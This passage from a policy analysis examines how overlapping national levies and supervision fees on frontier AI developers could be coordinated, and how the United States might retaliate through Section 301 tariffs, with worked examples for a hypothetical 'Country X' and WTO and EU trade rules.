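Market countries could also credit each other's levies when they claim the same sale. If two countries each charged 3 per cent on an €8m sale, the developer would owe €480,000. If the country of use collected first and the country where the customer signs the contract gave a credit, the developer would owe €240,000. The second country would lose its share, so countries with many company headquarters would probably resist.

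The fourth remedy is to have one lead regulator collect a single fee and divide it. The International Registration Plan already does this for trucks in many American states and Canadian provinces. The U.S. Supreme Court gave the example of a truck that drives 50 per cent of its miles in Pennsylvania, where full registration costs $400, 40 per cent in State A, where it costs $300, and 10 per cent in State B, where it costs $200. The owner pays each state the matching percentage of its full fee, for a total of $340 instead of $900.

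For AI, most of the saving would come from doing the common tests once. Suppose twenty national regulators would each spend €30m a year on supervising four frontier developers. The invented developer has 40 per cent of the four companies' revenue, so it would pay €240m a year. If a lead regulator did the common tests for €100m and each country spent €5m on local work, the total would be €200m and the developer would pay €80m.

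| Remedy | What the invented developer pays | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Local revenue only, at 0.1% | At most €60m | Countries with many users but little revenue |
| Common cap of 0.5% of worldwide revenue | At most €300m | All countries that charge, especially those with modest claims |
| Full credit in the home country | €1.2bn abroad, with the same amount off its home tax in the good year | The home country's treasury |
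| One lead regulator | €80m for supervision | National regulators that give up staff and control |

The choice of lead regulator would be contentious. The home country's regulator may know the developer best, but its government has an interest in the company's success. Under EU data protection law, Ireland's regulator leads oversight of many large American technology companies because their European head offices are there, and critics have often complained that it acts too slowly. A joint office would avoid relying on one government, though it would take longer to set up. Each country should keep the right to order its own test when it has a specific concern, but should pay for the test if the lead regulator considers it unnecessary.

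## Trade retaliation

A levy can cost Country X more than it raises, even if it overlaps with no other country's levy and the developer is willing to pay it. Most frontier developers are American, and the United States treats foreign charges on its technology companies as a trade matter. It can respond with tariffs on Country X's exports from industries unrelated to AI, such as wine, machinery or shoes.

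The main legal basis for U.S. trade retaliation is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the United States to impose tariffs and other penalties in response to foreign measures it judges unfair to its commerce.

### How a Section 301 case works

The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), the agency that runs American trade policy, can investigate a foreign measure on its own initiative or after a company petitions it. It asks the foreign government for talks, takes public comments and then decides, normally within 12 months, whether it has legal grounds to act against the measure. If so, it can propose tariffs, take comments on them, and impose or suspend them.

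The legal test under Section 301 is fairly easy to meet. According to ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), a measure can be "unreasonable" without breaking any international agreement, and the United States doesn't have to prove the "material injury" that some other trade laws require. A measure is "discriminatory" if, for example, it denies American companies national treatment (as good as local companies get) or most-favoured-nation treatment (as good as companies from any other foreign country get). The agency that investigates also decides the case and chooses the penalty.

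France's 3 per cent digital services tax was the first such tax to go through this process. USTR's *Notice of Action in the Section 301 Investigation* (2020) records that the agency opened the case on 10 July 2019, met French officials in November and ruled against the tax on 6 December. It proposed tariffs of up to 100 per cent on goods chosen from 63 product categories, and received nearly 3,800 written comments. France agreed in January 2020 to postpone collecting the tax. In July USTR chose a 25 per cent tariff on 21 categories with about $1.3bn of yearly imports, and suspended it for up to 180 days to allow more talks.

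USTR roughly matched this penalty to the tax. It expected France to collect about $450m from American companies for 2020, and the 25 per cent tariff on $1.3bn of goods comes to $325m. Suppose all four frontier developers in Country X are American and together sell €7.5bn there, so that a 3 per cent levy raises €225m. A penalty in the same proportion would be a 25 per cent tariff on about €650m of Country X's exports. That would hurt the targeted industries, but most countries could bear it.

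In June 2020 USTR opened cases on taxes in ten more jurisdictions. It ruled against six of them (Austria, India, Italy, Spain, Turkey and the UK) and closed the other four because no tax was in force. On 2 June 2021 USTR announced tariffs on goods from the six and suspended them the same day. That autumn the United States ended the French case and the six others without any importer having paid a tariff. The countries could keep their taxes until Pillar One took effect, and companies would later get credit for part of what they had paid.

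### The 2025 memorandum and the "revenge tax"

In a memorandum of 21 February 2025, President Trump told USTR to decide whether to renew the cases against France, Austria, Italy, Spain, Turkey and the UK, according to the trade law firm ST&R. The memorandum also covers foreign fines and regulations that hold American companies back or could force them to put their intellectual property at risk. A safety law can therefore lead to a trade dispute even if it raises no money.

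The penalties can fall on services too. In December 2025 USTR accused the EU of "discriminatory and harassing lawsuits, taxes, fines, and directives" against American service companies. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* reports that the agency pointed to its power to charge or restrict foreign services and named European companies that have free access to the American market, including Mistral AI, a French developer of AI models. If a country has its own AI developer, the US could impose a matching charge on that developer's American sales.

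Congress also considered retaliating through the tax system. Section 899, a proposed addition to the American tax code, would have raised taxes on companies and investors from countries with "unfair foreign taxes", including digital services taxes. In the version the House of Representatives passed in May 2025, the rates would have risen by five percentage points a year. A pension fund in Country X that received $10m in American dividends, taxed at 15 per cent under a treaty, would have paid $2m instead of $1.5m in the first year and more in each year after that, leaving less money for its savers.

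Congress dropped the proposal, which the law firm Cleary Gottlieb calls a "Revenge Tax", after the G7 reached an understanding in June 2025. In return, the other G7 countries agreed to exempt American groups from parts of the Pillar Two minimum tax, according to the firm's *Significant Tax Measures Remain in Flux for Large Multinational Groups* (2026). The understanding did not require anyone to abolish a digital services tax, so it gives Country X no protection if the country introduces a levy on AI revenue. Cleary Gottlieb adds that some Americans still threaten to revive the proposal if other countries are slow to carry out their side.

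### Which countries gave way

India and Canada gave up their taxes. In 2021, USTR found that India's levy discriminated against American companies, which was an easy case to make because the levy applied only to foreign companies (Johnson, *Ustr Suspends Section 301 Tariffs Against French Goods*). India removed that levy in 2024 and an older 6 per cent charge on online advertising in 2025. It had promised in 2021 to drop the first once Pillar One was in place, but it dropped both without Pillar One.

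Canada's 3 per cent digital services tax became law in June 2024, with the first payments due on 30 June 2025. Trump broke off trade talks over the tax on 27 June 2025, and two days later Canada announced that it would rescind it. USTR noted in an enforcement report that summer that Canada had not yet introduced the necessary legislation. The government put the repeal in a budget bill in November.

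| Country | Measure | American response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 3% digital services tax | 25% tariff decided in 2020 and never collected; threat of 100% on wine in 2026 | Tax kept |
| United Kingdom | 2% digital services tax | Tariffs announced and suspended in 2021 | Tax kept |
| India | Levies on foreign online sellers and on online advertising | Tariffs announced and suspended in 2021 | Levies abolished in 2024 and 2025 |
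| Canada | 3% digital services tax | Trade talks broken off in 2025 | Tax withdrawn |
| Brazil | Rules for technology and payment companies, among other complaints | 25% tariff on certain goods from July 2026 | Tariff imposed; changes proposed in November |

Dependence on the American market probably explains part of the difference. About three-quarters of Canada's goods exports go to the United States, compared with roughly a sixth of Britain's. Canada was also in wider trade talks, and stood to lose far more from their failure than the tax would raise. But American pressure does not always work. Austria, Italy, Spain and Turkey also kept their taxes after the first round of cases.

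Some governments have made promises about future laws instead. In its trade and investment deal with the United States, South Korea committed not to discriminate against American companies in its digital services policy, according to ITIF (2026). A Korean charge on AI developers would have to respect that commitment even if it were a fee rather than a tax.

### The threats of 2026

According to EY, Rebecca Burch of the US Treasury repeated in March 2026 that the United States was willing to act against countries with their own digital services taxes. On 15 June Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on French wine unless France dropped its tax. The threat came just before a G7 summit, according to 冯 (2026) in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai.

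On 26 June Trump extended the threat to all countries, saying that any country that imposed a digital services tax would "immediately be met with a 100% TARIFF" on all its goods, regardless of its trade agreements with the United States. CBS News' *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax* cites a Tax Foundation count in which about half of the European members of the OECD had proposed, announced or introduced such a tax. Trump referred to European countries that were close to introducing one, but did not say clearly whether countries that already had one would also face the tariff.

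The June threat is far out of proportion to the money at stake. Under the French precedent, Country X's €225m levy would lead to tariffs on €650m of its exports. Under the June threat, every product it sells to the United States would double in price at the border unless its exporters cut their prices.

As of 5 December 2026, the United States does not appear to have imposed a 100 per cent tariff on any country over a digital services tax. One reason may be that the president has lost the quickest legal way to impose one. In 2025 he used an emergency powers law to impose tariffs on most of the world at short notice, but the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the law did not authorise tariffs. USTR then said it would use Section 301 to pursue many of the same aims, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2026).

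Section 301 works more slowly. USTR took five months to rule against France's tax and a year to decide on a tariff. Country X's parliament would therefore probably have some months between passing a levy and seeing a tariff, unless USTR began investigating before the levy passed, as it did in 2020 with several taxes that were only proposals. Section 301 does not rule out a 100 per cent rate. A 1930 law that no president has used allows tariffs of up to 50 per cent on countries that discriminate against American commerce, but the courts would have to decide how quickly a president could act under it.

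The administration has meanwhile used Section 301 much more widely. In July it imposed tariffs on more than 60 countries for failing to enforce bans on goods made with forced labour (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). These replaced a temporary 10 per cent tariff on imports from around the world. On 25 November the US Trade Representative ruled against 14 economies for building too much manufacturing capacity (USTR, 2026). *New Section 301 tariffs target China, EU and 12 other trade partners* (Almazora, 2026) describes this as part of rebuilding a tariff programme that federal courts had cut down twice in 2026.

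Those cases give the United States bargaining power, although they are not about digital taxes. Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026) lists a draft maximum tariff of 25 per cent for India, which would fall to 17 per cent if India concluded a trade agreement. Singapore's would fall from 20 to 10 per cent. None of these tariffs was in effect by 3 December. In return for the lower rate, the United States could easily demand a promise not to tax American AI companies, without USTR ever investigating such a tax.

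### Tariffs over fines and rules

On 23 July 2026 the EU fined Google €890m under the Digital Markets Act. The next day Trump announced a Section 301 investigation, predicted "a substantial TARIFF" and said the penalties would be "entirely reversed". The market research firm TrendForce (2026) pointed out that an announcement does not start a case. The Office of the US Trade Representative has to publish a notice, define what it is investigating and take comments. It does not appear to have published a notice by early December.

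The case against Brazil ended in a tariff. After a year's investigation, USTR (2026) announced on 15 July that it would impose a 25 per cent tariff on certain Brazilian goods. Its complaints included ethanol, illegal logging and electronic payments, and it accused Brazil of "punishing U.S. technology companies for refusing to censor political speech". The Government of Brazil had formally objected two weeks earlier in its *Comments on the Notice of Determination Concerning Action Pursuant to Section 301* (2026). The tariff took effect on 22 July, with exemptions for products already subject to certain other tariffs, according to EY (2026).

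USTR set a single 25 per cent tariff for all its complaints, so nobody outside the administration can say how much of it was a response to the technology rules. But the case shows that a country without a digital services tax can still face a tariff partly over how it treats American technology companies.

For Country X, a large fine may carry more risk of retaliation than a modest yearly fee. A €1.8bn fine on the invented developer would equal 20 years of its €90m levy payments. ITIF lists penalties tied to global revenue among its objections to the Digital Markets Act, so basing the maximum fine on worldwide revenue adds to the risk. A fine is easier for the government to defend if the regulator explains how it calculated the amount and relates it to sales or gains from the breach.

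### Do digital taxes single out American companies?

The United States complains that governments choose the services and thresholds so that the tax falls on American companies and misses most of their own companies. A French newspaper that sells advertising on its website is in the same business as Google, but almost certainly falls below the €750m worldwide threshold. A French retailer may sell far more than that, but pays no digital services tax on goods it sells from its own stock. USTR also objected in its 2021 rulings that taxing revenue instead of profit conflicts with international tax principles. American companies already pay tax on their profit at home, and get no credit there for a digital services tax.

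ITIF also sees evidence of discrimination in the Digital Markets Act, because five of the seven companies it covers are American. That proportion alone does not show discrimination. If five of the seven largest companies in an industry are American, a neutral rule about size will also cover those five. Better evidence would be a European company of similar size, in a similar business, that the Act left out.

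Market countries reply that the thresholds are based on company size. The €750m figure is also the threshold for the worldwide minimum tax, which covers companies in every industry. Large companies can handle the paperwork, and small ones would cost more to supervise than they would pay. The tax also reaches income that would otherwise go untaxed in the customers' country. In the invented example, the group sells €3bn of services in Country X but reports a taxable profit of only €6.4m there. Some American states have similar taxes. Maryland taxes digital advertising at a rate that rises with a company's worldwide revenue, though companies have fought the tax in court.

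The Americans have the better argument about which services are taxed, because a government that wants to tax income from customers abroad has no obvious reason to include search advertising and leave out banking software. Their argument about company size is weaker, because the British tax also applies to British companies that are large enough. India's levy, however, was discriminatory in any ordinary sense.

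An AI levy would be harder to judge because Country X may have no frontier developer of its own, in which case even a neutral law would charge only foreign companies. Country X could show good faith by choosing its threshold for a reason unrelated to nationality, such as the cost of assessing small companies, and by keeping the threshold if a local company later grew past it.

### Would a safety fee count as a tax?

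Section 301 makes no exception for fees, so calling a charge a fee will not protect it from retaliation, though limiting it to the regulator's costs might. A fee that divides the regulator's €30m budget among developers would cost the hypothetical developer €12m a year, while a 3 per cent levy would cost it €90m.

| Test | €30m supervision fee | 3% levy for the general budget |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Pays for testing and inspection | Raises revenue |
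| Link to cost | Total cannot exceed the regulator's costs | Raises €225m, 7.5 times those costs |
| Domestic and Chinese developers | Can cover both | Can cover both |
| Similar American law | New York and Illinois charge developers for supervision | Maryland taxes digital advertising |

The link to cost is the most useful of these for Country X. The regulator could publish its budget, show how it divided the total and carry any surplus into the next year, as Ofcom does.

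The treatment of Chinese companies may matter more politically. Trump has complained that digital taxes and market rules "give a complete pass to China's largest Tech Companies". A charge based on revenue could exempt them by accident, because several Chinese developers give away their models' weights and may earn almost nothing in Country X. Charging the local companies that host those models would partly answer the complaint. If hosts earned €50m a year from Chinese models, their share of the €30m fee would be only about €200,000, but American developers could no longer say that their competitors' models were exempt. The safety tests should apply to those models too.

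New York's fee is Country X's best example of a similar American law. It would be awkward for the United States to call the same charge unreasonable abroad. The Trump administration could consistently object to both, however, because Trump signed an order in December 2025 telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The comparison is likely to persuade members of Congress and trade lawyers more than the White House.

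The obligations that come with the fee could also provoke retaliation. ITIF lists product redesign, data sharing and the forced sharing of proprietary technology among the grounds for a case against the EU. A demand from Country X's regulator for a copy of the developer's weights would probably provoke a stronger reaction than the €12m bill. The regulator could instead test the model on the developer's computers, under supervision, and keep no copy.

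A supervision fee that passes all four tests is much less likely than a levy to lead to tariffs, and no Section 301 tariff so far appears to rest on such a fee alone. But USTR has wide discretion, and a president looking for leverage in a broader dispute could add the fee to a list of complaints, as happened with Brazil's technology rules.

### What the rules on services trade require

The General Agreement on Trade in Services, a World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty, sets a narrower test than Section 301. Its most-favoured-nation rule applies to nearly all services, so Country X generally may not charge American developers more than Chinese ones for like services. National treatment applies only to services a country has listed in its schedule of commitments. Many countries listed computer services in the 1990s. It is arguable whether computer services include access to an AI model, but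 a WTO case about online gambling suggests that old commitments can cover new ways of delivering a service.

A law can break the national treatment rule without mentioning nationality if it changes the conditions of competition in favour of local suppliers. Suppose Country X charges a fee only to developers that earn at least €500m a year, and its own developer earns €400m. The United States could argue that Country X set the threshold to spare the local developer. That argument would be much weaker if the local developer earned €700m and paid the fee.

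The treaty has exceptions for measures needed to protect public order, human life or health, or to enforce laws on safety, privacy or fraud. These could help justify testing a dangerous model, but they would do little to justify charging foreigners more for the tests, because a government can protect people just as well while charging everyone on the same basis.

In the gambling case, Antigua and Barbuda challenged American laws that stopped its companies from taking bets online. The WTO's Appellate Body accepted in 2005 that the laws protected public morals, but the United States lost because it had not shown that it applied the ban equally to American companies offering remote bets on horse races. Country X's regulator would have the same problem if it tested foreign models every year but did not test a similar local model.

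Another exception allows unequal treatment meant to ensure fair or effective collection of direct taxes, which the treaty defines as taxes on income or capital. Country X would have difficulty using this exception, because it would have to tell a trade panel that its levy is a tax on income after arguing the opposite to keep the levy outside its tax treaties.

Even a strong legal case may not stop a tariff. *Section 301 Investigations* (2021), a Congressional Research Service brief, notes that the United States used Section 301 much less after the WTO was created, but can still choose it over WTO proceedings. A WTO panel ruled against American Section 301 tariffs on Chinese goods, but the United States appealed, which left the ruling without legal force. The WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked appointments.

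### Hitting back, for a bloc and for a small country

The EU's anti-coercion instrument, a law in force since December 2023, was written for threats like the one Trump made in June. It applies when another country uses or threatens trade measures to make the EU or one of its members change a policy. The European Commission has up to four months to examine the case. Member governments then decide by qualified majority whether the case amounts to coercion, so no single country has a veto. If talks fail, the EU can respond with tariffs, limits on foreign services and investment, exclusion from public contracts, or restrictions on intellectual property rights. The response must be proportionate to the harm.

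Access to services matters because the United States sells more services to Europe than it buys. ITIF puts American exports of digitally deliverable services to the EU at $191bn in 2022, with a surplus of $104bn. But it also reports that Europe relies on American technology for roughly 90 per cent of its cloud infrastructure. If the EU restricted American cloud or AI services, its own hospitals and banks would be among the first to suffer. A charge on those services would be easier for Europe to bear than a ban, although European customers might pay part of it.

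The instrument had never been used by the beginning of 2026. It is mainly useful as a threat, and the threat depends on governments with very different interests. Ireland hosts the European head offices of many American technology companies and sells large amounts of medicine to the United States. It has less to gain from a dispute over digital taxes than France, which has a tax to defend. France cannot respond alone because EU members share one trade policy, but the United States can still aim a tariff at French goods, as it did in 2020.

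Country X has fewer options if it is outside a bloc. It can put tariffs on American goods, but its own consumers would pay at least part of them and most American exporters would barely be affected. Suspending American copyrights or patents would suit an AI dispute better, because it would do little harm to the country's own economy and would hurt companies with influence in Washington. After the gambling case, the WTO gave Antigua permission to do this, up to a limit of $21m a year. The United States still did not open its betting market, and Antigua did not use the permission in the years that followed.

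The acceptable risk also depends on how much the threatened tariff would cost. If a 100 per cent tariff would cost Country X €3bn a year in lost profit and wages, a levy that raises €225m is worth the risk only if the chance of the tariff is below 7.5 per cent. For a €30m fee the limit is 1 per cent, though the fee is much less likely to provoke retaliation. If the penalty were on the French scale, a 25 per cent tariff on €650m of goods, Country X's exporters would lose about €163m even if they bore the whole cost. That is less than the levy would raise, so the government could compensate them and have money left.

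Several small countries could adopt the same levy on the same day. USTR could still respond to all of them, since it investigated ten jurisdictions at once in 2020 and acted against more than 60 countries in July 2026. But retaliation would cost American shoppers more than if one country had acted alone, because prices would rise on goods from the whole group at once, and no single government would be the obvious example to punish. Each government would still have a reason to drop out if the United States offered it a lower tariff, as it has offered India and Singapore in the disputes over manufacturing.
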